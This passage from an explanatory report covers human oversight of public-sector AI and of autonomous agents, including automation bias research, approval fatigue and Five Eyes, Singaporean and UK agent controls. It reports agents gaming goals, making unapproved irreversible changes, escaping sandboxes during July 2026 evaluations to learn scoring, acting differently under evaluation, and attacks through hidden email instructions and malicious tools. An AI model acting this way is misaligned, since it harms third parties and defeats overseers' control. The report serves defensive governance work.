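| Appeal | An official who did not take the original decision | Whether the decision stands |
| Periodic review | Senior responsible owner, with analysts | Whether to keep, change or withdraw the system |

**Design.** The owner's most important decision is to limit what a high rank can do. Here, a high rank sends a claim to an investigator and has no effect on payment. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* recommends a simpler, more explainable model for fraud detection where decisions must be transparent. It also recommends that the Data Custodian sign off the features, which are the information the model uses. The Custodian might refuse postcodes, for example, because they can act as a proxy for ethnicity.

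**Testing.** The UK government suggests that equal error rates between groups may be the most relevant measure of fairness in fraud detection. Suppose 1,500 of the 9,500 correct claims come from disabled people. The model flags 110 of these (7.3 per cent) and 240 of the other 8,000 (3 per cent). Disabled people with correct claims are then more than twice as likely to face a needless investigation. An investigator who sees one file at a time would not notice this, so the test team has to find it before launch.

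The team also has to test how the investigators review claims. It can give them claims with known outcomes, including correct claims that the model ranked high, and count how many they clear. If they clear far fewer when they can see the rank, the department could hide the rank until they have formed a first view.

**Launch.** The owner names the people responsible for oversight and confirms that they have enough time. Ten investigators working 140 hours a month have 2.8 hours for each of the 500 claims. If managers later send them 2,000 claims, they will have 42 minutes for each, which may be too little for a meaningful review. The department also tells investigators which uses it prohibits, such as citing the rank as evidence against a claimant.

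For each decision, the investigator reads the original claim, asks the claimant about anything unclear, decides and records the reasons. If the investigator stops a payment just because the model ranked the claim high, the decision is probably solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* makes the same point about recruitment, where a manager may properly consider a successful candidate but reject another because of a low score.

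The ranking itself may also be a decision. In an example from the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), a hospital triages patients by an algorithm's risk prediction, and the triage alone is automated decision-making if no person is meaningfully involved. Choosing claims for investigation is less clear-cut. If payments continue as normal, the effect on the claimant may be too small to count as significant. But if selection automatically suspends or delays the payment, Article 22C almost certainly applies, and so does the stricter rule for health data if the model uses any.

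**Appeal.** If an investigator stopped the payment after a genuine review, the claimant can use the ordinary routes for challenging a benefit decision. If the decision was solely automated, the claimant can also use the Article 22C safeguards. The ICO says the reviewer should have all the data that the system used and consider any new evidence from the claimant. The department must respond within a month, or three months for complex requests. A month is a long time to go without income, so a department that suspends payments automatically should set itself a much shorter limit.

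If the department is investigating a suspected crime, the law enforcement provisions of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* may apply instead. These allow it to withhold the safeguards where this is necessary to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

For periodic review, the ICO recommends tracking how often reviewers change decisions that people challenge, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. A low number of changes is harder to interpret, since the decisions may be good or people may not know they can object.

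The department can get better evidence by reserving 50 of the 500 monthly places for randomly chosen claims, without telling investigators which ones they are. Over a year, it would expect to find errors in about 30 of these 600 claims, or 5 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent of the ranked claims. If the two rates move closer together, the ranking is becoming less useful. The random sample would also reveal errors in low-ranked claims, which nobody would otherwise examine.

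The UK Government requires public bodies to be able to change or decommission a system that causes unacceptable harm. The owner should decide in advance which results would trigger this. For example, if after two quarterly reviews disabled people's correct claims were still more than 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as other people's, the department could withdraw the model and choose claims at random while it looked for the cause.

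## How well do people catch the mistakes of AI systems they oversee?

Human review protects people only if reviewers notice when the AI is wrong. To test this, experimenters plant wrong advice among an AI system's suggestions and count how often people correct it. The results vary widely, but professionals often accept wrong answers they would have avoided working alone, a tendency called automation bias.

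Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of the bias from a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. A real product would probably err less often, so the study shows that wrong suggestions can mislead specialists but doesn't measure how often this happens in hospitals.

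### Experiments with professionals

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice an AI system getting worse. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The experimenters told them the AI was 96 per cent accurate, but it was right in 90 per cent of the first ten cases, 60 per cent of the second ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

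In the first block, the participants' final answers were right 81 per cent of the time, less often than the AI would have been alone. In the last block, they overrode most of the wrong advice but were right only 58 per cent of the time, and would have done better without the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants said unprompted that the system had become less reliable. The participants' confidence in their own judgement had fallen faster than their trust in the AI.

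Half of the participants had to record their own answer before they saw the AI's. This did not improve results overall, although designers often recommend it, and in the last block this group did worse than the other (52 against 65 per cent). A department that hides a risk score until investigators have formed a first view should therefore check whether this helps. The experiment was small and took place in a laboratory, without patients or medical histories. The AI also deteriorated much faster than most real systems would.

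How well people catch a mistake also depends on its direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a student's grade of 5 out of 10. Teachers could work out the right grade from a list showing which of the student's answers were correct. It was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others read that an AI had.

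When the grade of 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up an average of 1.59 points from the right grade, compared with 1.39 for the other teachers. That is a 14 per cent difference, though a regression by Goulas and colleagues put it at 22 per cent. When the 5 was too generous, believing it came from an AI made no clear difference. No real student's grade was at stake, so the teachers may have taken less care than usual. If the same pattern holds for benefit claims, officials will be worse at catching an AI's wrongful refusals than its wrongful awards.

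Other studies find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and could earn more by finishing quickly. Three of the nine tested experts on realistic tasks, and they found much weaker evidence of bias than the other six.

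The best evidence from public officials at work comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. Some child protection workers could see an algorithm's prediction when deciding which reports to investigate. They shifted investigations towards children at greater risk, without following the predictions mechanically, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent. The trial compared workers with and without the tool, so it measured the benefit of adding an algorithm to human judgement, not how many of the algorithm's mistakes the workers caught.

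People can also trust an AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists did not perform better on average when they were given AI predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight. A reviewer who distrusts a good system will overturn some of its correct answers, so the review adds errors as well as removing them.

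### When does review reduce errors?

Suppose an AI system errs at rate e. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its correct outputs. Review then removes e·c errors per case and adds (1 − e)·f, so it reduces the total only if:

e·c > (1 − e)·f

The table applies this to 10,000 decisions. The rates are illustrative and do not come from any real system.

| AI error rate (e) | Errors caught (c) | Correct outputs overturned (f) | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
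|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40% | 1% | 300 | 120 | 97 | 277 |
| 3% | 40% | 2% | 300 | 120 | 194 | 374 |
| 10% | 40% | 2% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 780 |
| 1% | 40% | 1% | 100 | 40 | 99 | 159 |

If the AI makes errors in 3 per cent of its outputs, review helps slightly when the reviewer overturns 1 per cent of correct outputs and does harm when the reviewer overturns 2 per cent. The break-even rate is about 1.24 per cent. As the AI improves, review is less likely to help, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly overturn. A review process that was worthwhile at launch can become harmful after a model update, even if the reviewers work as before.

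The heart-sound experiment shows how large f can be. In its first block, the AI was wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the final answers were wrong in about 19 per cent. If the participants caught none of the AI's errors, they overturned about 10 per cent of its correct answers. If they caught all of them, they overturned about 21 per cent.

The formula treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are. In the second row of the table, review adds 74 errors overall, but it would still be worth having if each error it corrected were more than 1.6 times as harmful as each one it added. That could be true if the reviewer prevents wrongful suspensions of benefit but delays the recovery of some overpayments.

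### Approving hundreds of requests

The catch rate also depends on how many decisions a person has to make. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from confirming one request after another. The largest experiment on it used Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask its user to approve each command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

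An automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic used this result to justify making the checker the default, so it had an interest in a favourable result. The testers also worked in a test environment and may have been less careful than programmers protecting their own files. This could explain part of the low overall rate, but not easily the fall during sessions. The rate may have fallen because the testers who reached 50 requests had been hastier from the start.

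In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. This figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. They see fewer plans than commands and may find plans easier to judge, but they can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

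Interviews and incident reports support the idea that large numbers of prompts wear people down. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files.

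Asking people less often is therefore likely to work better than telling them to concentrate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of prompts by 84 per cent by automatically approving commands that run inside a sandbox. This is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Experienced users seem to make a similar change themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which they approved actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving individual actions ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed ("on the loop").

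### Ben Green's case against human oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveys 41 policies and finds that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that they cannot. Green argues that such policies can be worse than useless because they legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of a biased or inaccurate tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, without fixing the tool. If the tool causes harm, the blame shifts to that official and away from the agency that chose it and the vendor that built it.

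*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Avola, a decision-support tool whose entry in a public algorithm register states that caseworkers have the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance" because caseworkers may think the tool simply applies the law. It analyses how oversight could fail, but does not measure how often the caseworkers accepted wrong recommendations.

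Green proposes requiring agencies to justify human oversight before they rely on it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of review. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the system.

The experiments support only part of this argument. The child protection trial is hard to reconcile with a general claim that officials cannot work well with algorithms. But Green's point about legitimacy does not depend on every reviewer failing. An agency that has never measured how many errors its reviewers catch cannot honestly offer them as a safeguard, even if they catch most errors.

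### Can agencies make review work better?

The simplest improvement is to make correcting the AI as easy as accepting its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort.

Explanations are a less reliable way to help people catch mistakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not those recommendations were right. Teams of people and AI were no more accurate with explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. An explainable model may therefore help an auditor find a fault but not help a caseworker notice one.

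Warnings about particular answers look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 72 doctors to diagnose six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each answer, which the experimenters based on ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light partly checked the answers for the doctors, so the trial supports adding a second automated check at least as much as it supports better screen design. The general accuracy figure also needs to be current. Participants in the heart-sound experiment may have trusted a failing system partly because they had read that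 it was 96 per cent accurate.

People trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included this skill. Those who received AI advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those who received correct advice. The training may have reduced the effect of the errors, but the trial had no untrained group to compare against.

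The content of the training probably matters more than the number of hours. Rigissa Megalokonomou, who co-wrote the study of teachers, told Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see "specifically how and when their judgment is likely to go astray". Experience on the job may not teach them this. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians judged a fictitious treatment for patients whom an AI had misclassified. In the second experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but the physicians did not notice, according to Digital Health Insights.

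A second reviewer can prevent unnecessary changes. In the table's example where review does harm, with e at 3 per cent, c at 40 per cent and f at 2 per cent, the first reviewer proposes 314 changes, of which 120 are right. If a second reviewer with the same rates checks those cases independently, and a change goes ahead only when both agree, they correct 48 errors and add about four. This leaves 256 errors, compared with 374 after a single review. The second check reduces the number of AI errors corrected, but it reduces the number of correct answers spoiled by much more.

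This calculation fails if both reviewers make the same mistakes. In the Claude Code experiment, the automated checker missed 116 dangerous commands, and human testers rejected only six of them. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have rejected about 16. A second reviewer should at least not know what the first decided, which requires mixing some unchanged cases in with the proposed changes.

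US federal and state teams already audit a random sample of unemployment benefit decisions every quarter. These audits can reveal patterns of error, but they do not help claimants whose cases are not in the sample.

An agency can also divide cases between officials and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to weigh AI predictions properly, it is usually best to give each case to either a person or the AI. For public bodies, this would often mean fully automated decisions, which bring legal duties. A more cautious agency could let the AI close only the simple cases in the claimant's favour and leave the rest to officials.

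Whatever the design, the agency should test the staff and the system together before launch, with a control group. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, did this with Colorado's unemployment agency. Their tool drafts follow-up questions for the officials who decide claims. In a randomised trial on past cases, officials with the tool were no faster and produced no better questions than officials without it. Without a control group, the tool would have appeared to work, because the officials liked it and its results were much better than the historical record.

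### What a deployer should measure

To find out whether its oversight works, a deployer needs four numbers:

- **The AI's error rate (e).** Experts decide a random sample of cases afresh, without seeing the AI's output or the reviewer's decision.
- **The share of errors that reviewers catch (c).** The deployer plants known errors among ordinary cases and withdraws any that get through before they affect anyone.
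- **The share of correct outputs that reviewers overturn (f).** This comes from the correct cases in the same test.
- **The error rate of staff who work without the AI.**

How often reviewers overrule the system is easy to measure but can be misleading. In the harmful example, the AI makes 300 errors and reviewers change 314 outputs. A manager might conclude that the reviewers are catching almost every error, but 194 of those changes are wrong.

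Small tests can mislead too, especially about f. If reviewers wrongly overturn four of 200 correct outputs, the observed rate is 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.8 to 5 per cent. That range includes the break-even point of 1.24 per cent, so the test cannot show whether review helps. If they wrongly overturn 20 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 1.3 to 3.1 per cent. All of that range is above the break-even point, which is just enough to conclude that review does harm.

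Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for success: people and AI together should make fewer errors than the AI alone, or no more errors than people alone. The first standard is the right one when a deployer lists human review as a control on the AI's mistakes, because a reviewer could meet the second and still make the AI's output worse.

The deployer should break the results down by type of error, by group of claimants and by how long the reviewer has been working. It should also score the final action as well as the reviewer's assessment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee doctors read breast scans. Some kept the right classification but changed the patient's treatment plan because of a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19.4 per cent of the cases they had classified correctly. A caseworker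 might record that a claim looks genuine and still suspend the payment because the system flagged it.

Analysts as well as reviewers should watch for a decline in the system, since so few of the doctors noticed one. Analysts can see thousands of cases, so they are better placed to track the error rate. They should also repeat the test with planted errors after each model update, because a new model may make mistakes that the reviewers have not learned to recognise.

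## What changes when the AI system can act on its own?

When an AI system only gives advice, nothing happens until a person acts on it. The UK Government relied on this in its February 2025 Playbook, when it asked for human review before any irreversible step. An agent acts by itself, often taking dozens of steps in a row, and people cannot keep up. If an agent acts every six seconds and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each action, that one agent would need five reviewers. In a May 2026 blog post, reproduced by New Business, the NCSC lists actions too fast for meaningful review among the ways agents increase risk.

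Longer tasks also give mistakes more time to spread. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong and nothing corrects the mistakes, a task of 50 steps goes wrong about 40 per cent of the time. Someone who checks only the final result may not find the mistake until after the agent has emailed a supplier. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of a task, so the person who gave the original instruction may not know how many are running.

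### Five kinds of risk

In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its Five Eyes partners responded to these problems with *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which divides the risks into five kinds and illustrates each with a scenario.

Privilege risks come from what an agent has permission to do. An email assistant that can write to any inbox can do far more damage than one that can write only to its user's inbox. Agents prove their identity with secret keys, so an attacker who steals a key can act as the agent. Security software that looks for unusual behaviour may not detect this.

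Design and configuration risks come from the way an organisation puts the system together. In the agencies' example, a customer support agent checks its permissions once, at start-up, and keeps relying on the result. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component and uses those old permissions to reach customers' accounts. The agent is not isolated from the billing and refund agents, so the attacker moves on to them.

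Behaviour risks can arise without an attacker. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. This is specification gaming, where a system meets the literal goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the cyber security centre's parent agency, pointed to a real case in August. An AI assistant booking gym classes made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve places earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

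Structural risks arise between agents, as when one agent invents a figure, the next accepts it as fact, and a third acts on it. Tool selection is another weak point because agents choose tools partly by their descriptions and pick persuasively described tools more often. An attacker can therefore publish a malicious tool with an attractive description or a name similar to a genuine tool's.

The last kind, accountability risk, appears after something has gone wrong. If one agent planned a payment, another looked up the details and a third sent the money, the logs may not show which agent caused the error. Agents can also respond differently to the same prompt, which makes the failure hard to reproduce.

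### Controls at each stage

The agencies make more than 100 recommendations across four stages, without ranking them. The table gives the main ones.

| Stage | Mainly for | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | A separate identity for each agent; points where people can approve, interrupt or reverse its work; limits on what it can plan |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Tests at several levels of autonomy, attacks by the organisation's own testers, an approved list of tools, a way back to an earlier version |
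| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Threat modelling, access that grows in steps, isolation from other systems, a default of stopping and asking when uncertain |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Monitoring of every action, human approval for high-impact actions, short-lived credentials, limits on the rate of activity |

A deployer that buys an agent can't carry out the first two rows itself, but it can ask the supplier about them. For example, it can ask whether each agent has its own key and whether the supplier tested the agent with the tools and permissions the deployer plans to give it.

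Some of the controls are only instructions to the model, such as a list of things it must not do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends setting limits in the surrounding software wherever possible, since a model may fail to follow an instruction. Instructions can also be lost during long tasks. A model can hold only so much text at once, so the software around it compresses older material, and a rule given at the start may disappear. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the NCSC advises repeating critical instructions for this reason and never relying on prompts alone.

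### Breaking the chain in the procurement scenario

The agencies' scenario for privilege risks is the most useful for setting priorities, because the attack needs several separate weaknesses. In it, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to vendors. To save effort, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

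| Step | Control that could break the chain | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation grants broad access | Separate agents read contracts, write to vendors and prepare payments, each with only the access it needs | Misuse one of the three |
| It checks permissions only at launch | A central service checks every request against current permissions | Make requests that fall within the agent's proper role |
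| Other agents accept its outputs | Each agent checks important facts against a second source | Tamper with both sources |
| The attacker compromises a minor tool | The agent can use only approved tool versions, which staff verify regularly | Exploit a flaw that nobody has found |
| The tool's requests run with the agent's powers | The software checks who is asking and applies that person's or tool's own rights | Do whatever the tool itself may do |
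| The agent changes contracts and approves payments | A person approves first, and the agent receives a credential for that transaction only | Submit a payment that looks ordinary |
| The logs look normal | A separate monitor compares the agent's actions with its approved task, using logs that the agent cannot alter | Steal money before the alert |

The first control has the largest effect because it limits every later step. If the compromised tool belonged to the agent that reads contracts, the attacker could see confidential prices but not pay anyone.

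The agencies recommend that an agent present fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before each privileged action. The agent in this scenario was genuine and would have passed, so stronger authentication would have helped less than it seems. It would be more useful to check on whose behalf the agent is acting, since neither the minor tool nor an ordinary user had the right to approve payments.

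Human approval can fail too, even before the approver tires of requests. A request to pay £48,000 to a long-standing supplier looks routine if the screen shows only the name and amount. If the supplier's bank account changed yesterday, the approver needs to see that, along with a phone number for the supplier from a source the agent cannot edit.

Spending limits have a similar gap. If payments under £1,000 need no approval, an attacker can send 51 payments of £980 and take £49,980. A deployer therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each payment. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in one of IMDA's case studies, does this with its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the whole bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. The agent also receives reference codes instead of salaries and account numbers, so an attacker who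 deceives it cannot make it reveal the real details.

### Agent identity and permissions

Many organisations let software act through a shared account or an employee's login. When an agent does this, it is impossible to tell afterwards whether the employee or the agent deleted a file, or which of six agents did. The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, listed in a register, and want systems to refuse any unlisted agent. The organisation should regularly compare the register with the agents running. IMDA adds that every identity should be traceable to a responsible person or department, and that records should show whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular user.

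An agent's permissions should not exceed those of the person who authorises it. Suppose a manager who can read only one team's files asks an agent to prepare a staffing report. The agent should be able to read only those files, even if it also works for the head of human resources. If it starts a second agent to draw the charts, that agent may need only the finished totals. The agencies say such delegations should expire and leave a record of who granted what to whom, and that an agent should never be able to change its own privileges.

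According to Turner, the NCSC considers every key, login and open session an agent can reach to add to the damage the agent could do. The NCSC suggests placing a proxy, an intermediary program, between the agent and each service it uses. The proxy adds the password to each request, so the agent can use the service without holding it.

Existing identity systems do not fully support these rules. IMDA notes that most assign fixed permissions to a single individual, which works poorly when an agent acts for several people with different permissions or creates other agents. Until better systems are available, deployers can avoid some of the problem by running a separate copy of the agent for each user or team.

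An organisation should also test the system's access boundaries. Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, did this for the property developer CDL by logging in to seven accounts with different access rights and asking indirect questions about other departments. For instance, it asked about a hotel's quarterly revenue from an account with access only to property data. Knovel then compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

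### When a person must approve

The agencies' first rule on approval is that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, decide when it is needed. An agent that classified its own actions could be manipulated into treating a fraudulent payment as routine. The second rule is that no agent should carry out a high-impact action until a human has approved it. To apply this rule, the organisation classifies actions by their potential impact, likelihood and how easily someone could reverse them.

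The agencies do not provide a scale for this. Dayos, an automation company in another of IMDA's case studies, made its own for an agent that handles internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by the severity of a mistake, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60 per cent of requests alone. For another 30 per cent, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. The table combines Dayos's tiers with rules from the agencies and IMDA, and adds an example for payments.

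| Action | Impact of a mistake | Can someone undo it? | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file that the user may open | Usually low | Nothing to undo, unless the contents leak | None, but the system logs it |
| Reset a password | Low if the request is genuine | Yes | None, but a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| Correct a link between two business systems | Moderate | Partly | An engineer approves the proposed fix |
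| Email someone outside the organisation | Moderate | No | A person approves the message |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High | Seldom, once money has moved | A person approves after phoning the supplier |
| Delete logs or audit records | High | No | The system holds the request until a person has reviewed it |
| Change security settings | High | With difficulty | The agent may not do it |

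The password row shows how easily a classification can go wrong. Dayos treats resets as low in severity and fully reversible, but someone who impersonates an employee can use a reset to take over the account, and any emails the impostor has read remain compromised after the password is changed back. Dayos reports annual savings of $121,000 in licence costs but no error rate, so its tiers are a useful model, but there is little evidence of how well they work.

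The same action can need different rules depending on how likely it is to cause harm. A refund requested by a member of staff is less likely to be fraudulent than one an agent proposes after reading a customer's email, because the email may contain hidden instructions. A deployer could let the agent automatically pay staff-requested refunds of up to £50 but require approval for every refund it proposes after reading a customer's email.

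The agencies suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and both agreement among agents and human approval for actions with high stakes. The advice for moderate stakes looks weak, because agents that run on the same model may share blind spots, and agents in a group may check less carefully than one working alone.

A deployer that uses agents to check each other should therefore give one of them the job of finding faults, and write down what it must check. The deployer should still name a person who answers for the result. In its May blog post, the NCSC tells organisations to decide, before they connect an agent to real systems, who owns it, who approves its access and who can stop it. It adds that these people need the power and the incentive to intervene.

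IMDA recommends that the system refuse an action by default if the approver is on holiday or no rule covers the action. It also suggests keeping approval requests short and clear, and letting approvers edit an agent's plan instead of just accepting or rejecting it.

### Widening autonomy in stages

An organisation can change an agent's autonomy without changing the model. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement:

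1. The agent proposes, and a person reviews and approves every action.
2. The agent and a person work together, with approval at significant steps.
3. The agent works alone and asks only at critical steps or after failures.
4. The agent works alone and a person observes, perhaps only by auditing it afterwards.

The agencies recommend giving an agent little access and autonomy at first, expanding both as evaluations justify it, and reversing the expansion after failures. They also recommend rules that cut an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. The NCSC suggests running agents only during office hours, when staff can watch them, before letting them work at night or at weekends.

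GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has tried this with programming agents. In October 2025 it gave its employees two of them, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, for use only on non-critical systems with less sensitive data. It blocked the agents from using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. It added Claude Code in April 2026. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a list of approved outside tools. By the time of IMDA's account in mid-2026, GovTech was beginning to extend the agents to developers in other agencies, with vendors and contractors to follow. It had also found approvals burdensome, so it let users run some commands in a sandbox without approval each time.

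None of the agencies sets a numerical threshold for giving an agent more autonomy, and even a record without failures can be weak evidence of reliability. If an agent completes 300 supervised actions without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, 10,000 actions a month would produce 100 failures, which may be acceptable for booking meeting rooms but not for changing benefit payments. The deployer should also count only actions like those it plans to allow, because 300 successful file searches are little evidence that an agent will handle its first payment correctly.

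The agencies warn that agents may also behave differently during evaluation. A deployer should therefore keep monitoring an agent after widening its access, and compare its behaviour with how it behaved during the supervised period. A new model or tool is a good reason to go back a stage until new tests have passed.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber security evaluation broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry into the incident by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. About 1,200 agents were involved, and they coordinated even though OpenAI had placed them in separate sandboxes. METR reported in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

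Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident. In ten of 122 runs of a cyber security exercise, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

These cases are weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent will misbehave, but better evidence about containment. The agents had been assigned to attempt cyber attacks, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed that OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards that normally restrict such activity. Even so, organisations with unusual expertise lost control of agents during their own tests. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, told Scientific American that the incidents of that summer had different causes, but that nobody was monitoring the agents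 in any of them. A deployer should therefore monitor agents from outside the sandbox, for instance on the network, so that the monitoring still works if the sandbox fails.

### How the Australian, UK and Singaporean guidance differs

Singapore's digital ministry launched IMDA's framework for agentic AI in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a world first for businesses. IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes.

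| Guidance | Approach to human control | Most distinctive advice |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes, May 2026 | A person approves high-impact actions in advance | Use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks |
| Singapore, revised May 2026 | A person approves at significant checkpoints, and the organisation audits the approvers | Never give an agent more authority than the person it works for |
| Australian addendum, June 2026 | Agencies set decision points and may watch agents "on the loop" | Control what agents remember |
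| NCSC interim advice, August 2026 | The degree of oversight depends on the possible consequences | Run every agent in a sandbox |

IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch every agent in a large organisation, so it concentrates on whether approvals still work. It recommends tracking how often people overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, because very few refusals or very fast answers may mean they no longer read the requests. These figures are only warning signs, and a test with planted errors would show more clearly whether people are checking what they approve.

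The Digital Transformation Agency devotes one statement in the Australian addendum to agent memory. An agent that remembers earlier work could carry one claimant's medical details into another claimant's case. Agencies should specify what information an agent may keep, where it came from, how long to keep it and when to delete it. Another statement covers decision points and approvals, which are meant to stop an error at one step from spreading to the next.

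The addendum also calls for auditable logs of an agent's reasoning, so that people can review its decisions. IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes down may not accurately describe why it acted. An agency should therefore also keep a record of what the agent read and did, and rely on that record when it differs from the written reasoning.

The NCSC's advice is the most technical. It describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running locally. The strictest level offers the most protection, but it would prevent an agent from emailing a supplier or searching the web. For most office tasks, a deployer will have to allow a list of connections and ask a person to approve any others. The NCSC also wants outsiders to be able to recognise an organisation's agents, for example from their internet addresses, so that they know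 whom to contact if an agent disrupts their systems.

The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace this advice and expects good practice to change as evidence accumulates. It tells organisations to keep reassessing whether an agent's autonomy still matches the risk they are willing to take, as Infosecurity Magazine reported.

### Should agents do only low-risk tasks?

The Five Eyes agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, mainly because nobody can yet assess agents reliably. Small changes in wording can alter the result of a security evaluation, and tests cover only some of the conditions of real use. Standards and security tools are also immature. Greater autonomy makes every design flaw more damaging, so the agencies would give up some efficiency to have actions that people can contain and reverse.

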